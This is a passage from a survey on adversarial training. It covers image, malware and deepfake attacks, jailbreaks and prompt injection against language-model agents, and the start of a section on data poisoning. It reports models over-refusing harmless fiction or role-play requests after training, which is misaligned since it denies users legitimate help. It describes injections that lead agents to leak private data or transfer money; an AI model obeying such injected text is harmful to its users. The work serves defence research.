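| Larger budget | Moves every feature further than in training | (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.3, 0.8), and the score falls to −0.2. |
| Another measure of size | Makes a large change to a few features and leaves the rest alone | Lowering the first feature by 0.5 gives (0.1, 0.5), which scores −0.3. |
| Rotation, shifting or warping | Moves values to other positions | Swapping the features of (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.9), and the score falls from 1.6 to −0.5. |
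| Visible patch | Replaces a small area with anything at all | Setting the first feature to 0 gives (0, 0.5), which scores −0.5. |
| Unrestricted change | Does anything that leaves the correct label the same for a person | The attacker may use any input that a person would still call "positive". |

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. Besides the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, researchers often use the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all the features. On (0.6, 0.5) the classifier is safe up to a budget of about 0.23 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.31 in $\ell_2$ and 0.35 in $\ell_1$. These budgets are close because there are only two features. A standard ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and changing each of them by 4/255 gives an $\ell_1$ size of about 2,360. Painting a white square of 28 by 28 pixels on a black background has nearly the same $\ell_1$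 size but is far outside the $\ell_\infty$ box.

*Auto-ART* tested ten leading defences from RobustBench under several norms. Averaged over the norms, robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ alone, and under the worst norm it was 23.5 points lower. $\ell_1$ attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes.

Rotations and shifts are hard to describe with any of these norms. Moving a photograph by a few pixels hardly alters it for a person, but it can greatly change many of the pixel values. The input (0.9, 0.2) is a small example of this. It keeps its label when each feature changes by up to 0.53, but not when the two features are swapped. A sticker on a road sign does not need to be subtle, and the phishing pages described earlier, with their cropped and blurred images, were closer to unrestricted changes than to those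 the min-max formula covers.

Some protection carries over to attacks that the training did not cover. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares 21 attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, including semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour or brightness. Training against pixel changes improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to pixel changes. Across all pairings of training and test attacks, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

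### A larger budget

Hou and Liu trained each network on a single perturbation budget, and the networks lost robustness quickly outside that budget. The network trained at 1/255 was 86.80 per cent accurate at that budget but only 51.01 per cent accurate at 4/255. The right training budget therefore depends on how strong the attacks will be, which the developer rarely knows.

Hou and Liu's solution is a single network that takes the budget as an extra input. A small added module converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. During training, the budget varies at random between five levels from 0 to 8/255. When given the correct budget on CIFAR-10, the smaller of their two networks beat the best single-budget network at all four nonzero levels but lost by about one point on unaltered images.

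But the user has to set the budget without knowing how large an attack will be. With the setting at 0 and an attack at 8/255, accuracy was only 11.68 per cent. Always using 8/255 is safer. It lowers clean accuracy from 93.85 to 87.44 per cent, which is still better than the 84.07 per cent of the network trained only at 8/255. The approach was much less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the larger network was 21.82 per cent accurate at 8/255, compared with 39.61 per cent for the same architecture trained only at that budget. The CIFAR-10 tests also stopped at 8/255, so they do not show how well the network resists attacks beyond the trained range.

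### Why different kinds of robustness can conflict

Training a model on every kind of change can still fail to make it robust to all of them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another, even with unlimited data and computation.

Their proof uses the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues from the previous section, which has one strong feature of +1 or −1 and 100 weak features that average 0.3 times the label. Suppose a "noise" attacker may move every feature by up to 0.6, as before, and a "sparse" attacker may move the features by a total of 2, divided among them in any way.

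The noise attacker defeats a classifier that averages the weak features but not one that uses only the strong feature. The sparse attacker defeats the strong-feature classifier, because its whole budget is enough to turn that feature from +1 to −1. The same budget applied to the weak features shifts their average by only 0.02, which rarely changes the averaging classifier's prediction.

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem says that no cleverer classifier escapes this. For any classifier $f$,

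$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $R_\infty$ is the error rate under the noise attack and $R_1$ the error rate under the sparse attack. Always answering "+1" achieves the same average error of one half.

The two attackers can produce identical inputs from opposite labels. Suppose the label is +1 and the noise attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.6. The strong feature still has the distribution typical of +1, but the weak features now have the distribution typical of −1. If the label is −1 and the sparse attacker reverses the strong feature, the input has these same distributions. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, and an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so a classifier's error rates under the two attacks must add up to at least 1.

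A second theorem covers shifts and rotations. Here the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can then fail to detect it, while one that ignores all $N$ positions has only weak features left, which noise reverses. The average error is therefore at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction gives $N = 49$.

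The theorems show that a developer cannot rely on more training to remove such a conflict. Real images are much more complicated than the data in the theorems, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, so some datasets may not contain one.

### Training on several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh also tried training networks against several attacks. In one version, each training step uses whichever attack raises the network's loss on the image the most. In the other, each step uses all the attacks and averages the losses.

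On CIFAR-10, the conflict between defending against different attacks was moderate. A network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255 was 71.0 per cent accurate against them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose between those changes and $\ell_1$ changes, and to 8.7 per cent when the second option was a small rotation and shift. Training on both attacks in each pair, with the worst-case method, raised those two accuracies to 61.1 and 65.7 per cent. Without this conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2 and 71.0 per cent, the accuracies of specialised networks on the harder attack in each pair.

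Results were worse on MNIST, usually the easier dataset. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together appeared to resist them all, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent under attacks that do not use gradients. The cause was again gradient masking. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and the network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. This protects against an attacker who can raise each pixel only slightly. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but gradient attacks do not find these changes because the gradient is zero below it.

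Attackers can also combine changes. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against both noise and rotation, combining a fraction of the allowed noise with a fraction of the allowed rotation cut accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had a smaller effect, cutting accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. These results fit another of Tramèr and Boneh's proofs, which shows that for a linear classifier, mixing two such norm-limited changes never does more damage than the stronger of the two alone, but mixing noise and rotation can.

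These methods need more computation with each attack added. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this by choosing one type of attack at random at each training step. Later work has concentrated on accuracy. For example, *S2O* (2026) adds to an earlier method a term based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best CIFAR-10 accuracy to date, for its setup, against attacks under three norms together.

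*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several sets of weights to handle different kinds of attack, instead of relying on one set to resist them all. Zhang and Wang start with one network trained against $\ell_1$ attacks and another trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and find a curve of intermediate networks that connects them. They use several networks from this curve as "experts". In the layers that matter most for robustness, a small router sends each input to one expert, and the other layers are shared. An attacker can try to make the router choose the wrong expert, so Zhang and Wang exclude experts that are very weak against any of the norms.

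Compared with the best earlier method tested, accuracy against attacks under all three norms together rose by only 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The three norms also do not cover patches or rotations.

### Malware detection

In many applications, the likely attack is very different from pixel noise. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that converts a Windows program into an image and classifies the image. They used nine months of malware from 2024. In each of five rounds, they trained the detector on older files plus 500 from the latest month, then tested it on the following month's malware.

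The researchers tried two attacks. PGD used full knowledge of the model and altered the image directly, so the result might not correspond to any program that runs. MalGuise used only the detector's scores and altered the program itself. It rerouted function calls through a new section of the file, where it added instructions that had no effect, so the malware still worked. The success rates in the table cover only malware that every version of the detector caught before the attack, so the rates can be compared across versions.

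| Adversarial training | PGD success at 8/255 (%) | MalGuise success (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise, latest month's files only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, older and latest files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no reliable protection against MalGuise. Across all six PGD-trained versions, MalGuise succeeded in 10.2 to 15.0 per cent of cases, compared with 12.9 per cent for the undefended detector, and the variation between months was larger than these differences. The detector trained on PGD at a budget of 2/255 held PGD to a 3.2 per cent success rate at that budget, but at 8/255 the rate was 75.9 per cent.

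Li and colleagues say robustness did not transfer because PGD makes small changes across the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. They also suspect that the detector's design makes MalGuise less effective even without adversarial training, since the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against a different detector. An attacker needs malware that still runs, so a developer who trained only on PGD would have made the detector robust to the less realistic attack. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, running two detectors, one trained on each attack, and blocking a file if either flags it. An attacker would then have to evade both, but false alarms could rise.

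### Deepfake detection

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), Serrano, Umlil and Thomas used attacks that are much more alike, yet training on one still did not protect well against the others. They tested five detectors on FaceForensics++, a dataset of real and manipulated face videos, using FGSM (the one-step fast gradient sign method), PGD, and FPBA, an attack designed for deepfake detectors that also exploits an image's frequency patterns. All three attacks could change each pixel value by up to 9/255. Adversarial examples made up a fifth of the training images. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five detectors.

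| Attack used in training | FGSM success (%) | PGD success (%) | FPBA success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 99.6 | 85.8 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| PGD | 31.1 | 0.1 | 29.5 |
| FPBA | 32.1 | 52.3 | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Individual detectors show the same pattern. After Xception, a widely used image network, was trained on FGSM, FGSM attacks succeeded against it 0.05 per cent of the time, but PGD attacks succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time. When the training included two of the attacks, the one left out still succeeded in about 30 to 36 per cent of cases on average.

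These results are odd, because the three attacks share a perturbation set. A detector that was stable over the whole set would resist all of them, and one trained on PGD should easily resist the weaker FGSM. The experimental design probably explains much of this, because Serrano and colleagues built their test images on the original, undefended detectors and did not attack the retrained ones afresh. A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognise the traces of one attack, without becoming stable over the whole set. An attacker who computed new alterations on the retrained detector would probably exceed the near-zero success rates.

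The large gains from adversarial training on FaceForensics++ did not carry over to a second dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a method that the detectors had not seen, and attacks sometimes succeeded more often after the training. Their average success rate was 53.0 per cent against the original detectors, 59.1 per cent after training on all three attacks and 66.1 per cent after training on FGSM alone. Some of these successes were probably ordinary detector errors, because the detectors were also less accurate on unaltered images from this dataset.

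### Attacks built on robust models

Adversarial training can also affect the security of other people's models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on one model, called the surrogate, and uses it against another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones.

Researchers adversarially trained 36 image classifiers on ImageNet. To test transfer, they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 images by up to 16/255, using an attack designed to transfer well, and measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

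| Surrogate | Accuracy of ordinary targets (%) | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained targets resisted attacks crafted on ordinary surrogate models fairly well, but did very poorly against attacks crafted on other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues think this is because adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same robust features, such as an animal's head and legs, so an attack on those features works on many networks. Ordinary networks depend more on textures and backgrounds, in ways that differ between models, so attacks crafted on them transfer less well unless the two architectures are closely related.

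The size of the attack complicates these results. The models were trained at a budget of 2/255 but tested at 16/255, and under direct PGD attack their accuracy was already below 13 per cent at 5/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that tests at 16/255 can overstate transfer, because such a large alteration may damage the picture enough to confuse any model. In their own test at that budget, plain PGD on an ordinary network fooled other ordinary networks only 6.2 per cent of the time, while PGD on an adversarially trained network fooled ordinary ones 78.5 per cent of the time. Size alone therefore cannot explain the transfer, but alterations computed on a robust model may be better at destroying what makes an object recognisable.

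At 4/255 the effect was much smaller. PGD examples made on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another 5.8 per cent of the time on average, while direct attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 14 to 42 per cent of the time. The classifiers therefore share some weaknesses, but an attacker gains little from them at this budget. The pattern also appeared in systems that answer questions about images. Attacks made with an ordinary image encoder almost never transferred to adversarially trained encoders, but attacks made with one adversarially trained encoder sometimes worked on another nearly as often as a direct attack.

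The most serious result concerns purification, a different defence that tries to remove the alteration before the image reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others clean it up with an image generator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks through one simple generator-based purifier and tested them on eight other purifiers and on the classifier alone. At 4/255 the attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25.7 per cent for PGD attacks that ignored the purifier. All the systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, which would make transfer easier than it usually is in practice. These conditions are not enough by themselves, because attacks computed through a simple blurring filter succeeded less than 14 per cent of the time against four of the five generator-based purifiers.

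Awad and colleagues' results mean that an attacker can use a robust model published by someone else to attack a company's image classifier. Adversarial training still helps the company against attacks built on ordinary models, but this advantage shrinks as robust models become easier to obtain. An attacker who finds no suitable public model may be able to copy a private one by querying it. The purification results suggest that keeping a purifier private is also a weak safeguard, because an attack computed on a public purifier may still work against it. Switching at random between several purifiers would help little if the same altered image gets through most of them.

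## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

Jailbreaks and prompt injection, like evasion attacks on image classifiers, target a trained model through its input. Adversarial training can therefore address them, and large developers now use it. But text has no natural perturbation set, so the robustness expected from the min-max formula does not carry over.

In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt meant to get help that the developer has trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text contains instructions that conflict with those of someone the model should obey. The injection is direct if the user types it, for example to override the rules a company has set for its customer-service assistant. It is indirect if it arrives in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending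 Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts jailbreaks as a type of direct injection, while other researchers treat them separately.

Refusing is a good response to a jailbreak but a poor one to an indirect injection, where the user has asked for something harmless. If an email contains a planted instruction, for example, the model should ignore that instruction, use the rest of the email and complete the user's task.

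The attacker's position can also differ from the one in the image formula, where the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each input. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who has to write one injection without seeing the user's private data, and who wants it to work on as many people as possible:

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,p)}\big[A(M(u,p,d))\big]$$

Here $d$ is the injected text, $u$ the user's request, $p$ the private data and $M(u,p,d)$ the model's output. $A$ is 1 if that output sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The maximum is now outside the average, so the attacker must choose one text for all users. Suppose one text works only on Ann's assistant and another only on Ben's. An attacker who can tailor the text to each person always succeeds, but one who must send both people the same text succeeds half the time. Tests that search for a new attack on every task are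 therefore harder for the model to pass than tests that use one shared text.

### Why text is harder than images

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers studying adversarial attacks moved on to language models before solving the much simpler problem of small pixel changes. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

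Part of the difficulty is that text is discrete. A model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If PGD moved a token's numerical representation slightly, there would usually be no token at the new position. Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues describe the available search methods as close to random search and say that people still found better attacks than programs did.

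Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, the model found more working attacks than the human contestants had. Better attackers make adversarial training more effective, but nobody knows how close their attacks come to the worst case.

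The set of allowed inputs is also harder to define for language models. Attacks on image classifiers are limited to changes that leave the original label correct. If a developer wants a language model never to give certain kinds of help, the set has to include all possible text. Some prompts in that set still should not count as successful attacks. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues see no clear general rule for deciding which attacks are valid.

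For indirect injection, developers can at least restrict where the attacker writes. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and sometimes limited the format or length. These limits give a usable threat model, though they barely restrict what the text may contain.

The loss function is also harder to write down because "harmful output", unlike a misclassified image, has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge outputs, and Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters outputs with a similar judge will score well without necessarily being safe.

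The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In an invented example with 100 attacks, model A refuses 60 and gives harmful help in 10 cases, while model B refuses 80 and gives harmful help in 15. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rates are 40 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so B looks safer. If only harmful help counts, the rates are 10 and 15 per cent, so A looks safer. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that its ranking of seven models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, changed with the measure of success.

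Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaks in one respect. If the injected instruction is to transfer money, a program can check whether the agent transferred it. This may be one reason the most detailed recent results on adversarial training concern injection rather than jailbreaks.

### Three ways of training

The most direct method is to collect jailbreak prompts that work, pair each with a good answer and train the model on the pairs. In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published the R2D2 training method and HarmBench, a set of tests for jailbreaks. R2D2 used GCG, an automated search for strings of tokens that break a model, to keep updating its collection of prompts during training, so the attacks changed as the model improved. *CHASE* (2026) criticises R2D2 and other methods of that time because researchers typically trained and tested them on the same family of attacks,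 although HarmBench also contains other kinds.

Another method avoids searching through text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then computes further lists, called activations. These can change by small amounts, so the developer can use gradients much as with images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

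Here $x$ is a prompt, $h(x)$ its embeddings or activations, $y$ the answer the developer wants and $\delta$ a change of limited size. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues applied this method to embeddings, while Stephen Casper, Abhay Sheshadri and their colleagues applied it to activations and called the activation version latent adversarial training.

This method again defines a perturbation set, but the set doesn't match what an attacker can do. There may be no text that produces the perturbed activations $h(x)+\delta$, and a cleverly worded prompt may produce activations far outside the budget. Rando and colleagues say that neither this method nor training on known attacks gives a model whose security anyone can formally quantify, and that the first evaluations of some language-model defences were too optimistic.

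The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models together this way. GPT-Red writes an attack, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules of the scenario. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

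Using a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues compared training against a learning attacker with training against a fixed one. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct injections that had not been used in training. With only one defender, however, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made it look for the weaknesses of each.

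### What developers have reported

Google DeepMind built its adversarial training data for Gemini 2.5 from simulated conversations in which the model used tools such as email and handled invented private data. Shi and colleagues ran automated prompt-injection attacks on these conversations and kept the successful attacks. To get a correct response to each, they explicitly warned the model about private data and kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model on the results and added reinforcement learning.

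A fixed set of 1,799 prompts built to defeat Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time against that model and 18 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran three automated search methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The attacker tried to steal a passport number through either an email tool, which had been part of the training, or a calendar tool, which had not.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Email, Gemini 2.5 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 (%) |
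|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fell from 89.4 to 42.1 per cent, a large improvement but far smaller than tests with fixed prompts had suggested. Training worked best against Beam Search, which produces random-looking tokens, and worst against TAP, which produces ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor. Shi and colleagues suspect that this made the natural-language attacks more effective, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's.

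Google DeepMind recommends adversarial training as one layer of defence among several. Adding the written warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the TAP attack's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The same warning held it to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0, which had not had the adversarial training, so in this test a sentence or two in the prompt reduced successful attacks more than the training did. But the warning is hard to use in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to share their data. OpenAI also uses several layers, combining trained refusals with separate classifiers and later checks for abuse.

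OpenAI reports better results for GPT-5.6, which it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks from GPT-Red. The company held out the stronger half for testing, along with some whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test and 89 per cent in one. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded. GPT-5.5 failed six times as often as GPT-5.6 on a benchmark of direct injections, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Hacker News (2026).

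GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written for the 2025 competition, but they wrote those attacks for older models. The fresh attacks came from the same attacker that had supplied the training data. Neither test shows how the model would fare against a skilled person or a different program attacking it directly. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images.

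The success of an attack depends on the number of attempts as well as on the attacker. In late 2025 Gray Swan, a security company, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The observed 63 per cent suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds more often than not.

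Results also depend on the model's task. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers got through 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. By July 2026 the figures were much lower. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model), says no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. These figures describe finished systems, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

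Jailbreak resistance has improved less steadily. In September 2026 OpenAI said that new training techniques had made GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, and attacks that merely disguised the request almost always failed. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's responses, and newer versions were not always more robust. But disguised requests were the most successful type of attack on the seven smaller models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. The large developers seem to have dealt with fixed disguises but not yet with attackers who keep adapting.

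### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request resists all jailbreaks but is useless. Evaluations should therefore measure how well a model handles harmless requests as well as how often attacks succeed, just as they should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. Performance on harmless requests is harder to measure than clean accuracy because people use language models for so many different things.

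*CHASE*, which also trains a model against a learning attacker, reports that the trained model tended to refuse harmless requests set in fiction, role-play or games. Attackers often use the same framings, and *CHASE* cites an earlier finding that 98 per cent of jailbreak prompts collected from real use involved some kind of pretence. The training had taught the model to treat the framing as a warning sign, which stops many attacks but also leads it to refuse harmless requests, such as a novelist's innocent question.

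Recent system cards describe both more and less cautious models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users its systems flag as potentially high risk, which spares most people the extra refusals if the flags are accurate.

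Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not always make a model worse at ordinary tasks, contrary to a common view. At launch, the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. However, a general ranking could easily miss a small rise in needless refusals.

### Variety in the training attacks

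*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training on a larger collection of discovered attacks can give less protection than training on a smaller one. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 560 practice tasks paired a harmless user request with an instruction that the attacker wanted the agent to follow.

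PISmith looked better than RL-Hammer at finding attacks. On Qwen3-4B, it found at least one working attack for 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks in total, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. He and colleagues then retrained both models on each collection, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, which taught the agent to copy actions recorded without an attack.

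They tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using three attacks that had not appeared in training. One was fixed, and the other two searched for a working injection, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each case. The last column covers the researchers' own attack tool.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer attacks (%) | Trained on PISmith attacks (%) | Trained on PIPETTE attacks (%) |
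|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the better agent in only one of the four set-ups. The gap between the two collections is largest in the first row, at 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, and is only one or two tasks out of 40 in the other rows. The Llama rows are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because the tools had collected similar numbers of attacks on that model, 1,783 and 1,671.

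The test was also deliberately hard, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. He and his colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

He and colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few techniques. Both tools are rewarded for attacks that work, so once they find a good technique they can reuse it on task after task. They have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. An agent trained on thousands of versions of the same trick may learn to resist that trick and little else. OpenAI's trouble with attackers trained against a single defender is consistent with this explanation.

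To test this explanation, He and colleagues had one language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained attacks outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 during the search, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early stage. The score relies on the second model's judgement, which nobody has checked against human ratings.

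Their remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique that the collection does not yet explain. With this reward, the score for Qwen3-4B rose to about 0.60, and agents trained on these attacks were the most robust in all four set-ups. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, so the study gives no reason to prefer small collections. It also does not prove that variety caused the improvement, because the tools sampled tasks differently.

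Ordinary retraining also made the agents worse at completing tasks when there was no attack. The original Qwen3-4B agent completed 61.86 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, but after training on RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks it completed between 49.48 and 60.82 per cent. Llama dropped from 40.21 per cent to between 15.46 and 29.90 per cent. The Llama agents trained with supervised fine-tuning did worst, at about 16 per cent, and some of their apparent robustness may be because they completed so few tasks.

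He and colleagues suggest that the usual reward in reinforcement learning is too crude. It is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without following the injection, and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops halfway gets the same 0 as one that sends money to the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token $t$ that the agent writes:

$$r(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(t \mid \text{told to follow the injection})}$$

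The developer can compute this during training because the position of the injection is known. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, its score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. A token that fits the attacker's goal better gets a negative score. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request.

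With the complete method, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95 per cent of the attack-free tasks and Llama finished 41.24 per cent, both slightly more than the original agents. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against either model. The researchers ran the two search attacks against Llama and two larger models, and the table shows the more successful attack in each case.

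| Model | Original model (%) | Earlier training-based defence (%) | PIPETTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5 | – | 10.0 |

These rates come from the same 40 tasks, so 2.5 per cent is a single task. The searches used a small attacking model, with 4 billion parameters, and gave it no instructions written to defeat PIPETTE, so a stronger or better-informed attacker would probably do more damage. PIPETTE also collects all its training attacks against the original agent and does not repeat the process on the retrained agent, so it cannot correct any new weaknesses that retraining introduces.

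## Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data a model learns from, whereas the attacks described so far change the input to a finished model. The inputs a poisoned model later receives can be normal. Adversarial training protects well against poisoning that keeps every label correct and changes each training input only slightly. It offers no guarantee against other forms of poisoning, and it can make a false label more harmful.

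Some poisoning attacks, called availability attacks, lower a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. In both cases the attacker has nothing left to do once training starts, whereas a backdoor attacker still has to put the trigger in a later input.

Targeted poisoning is also harder for a developer to notice than poisoning that lowers accuracy generally. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that a developer can measure a general loss of accuracy before releasing a model and change the training to deal with it. Targeted poisoning barely changes accuracy, since misclassifying one more image in a test set of 10,000 lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

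### Why adversarial training needs correct labels

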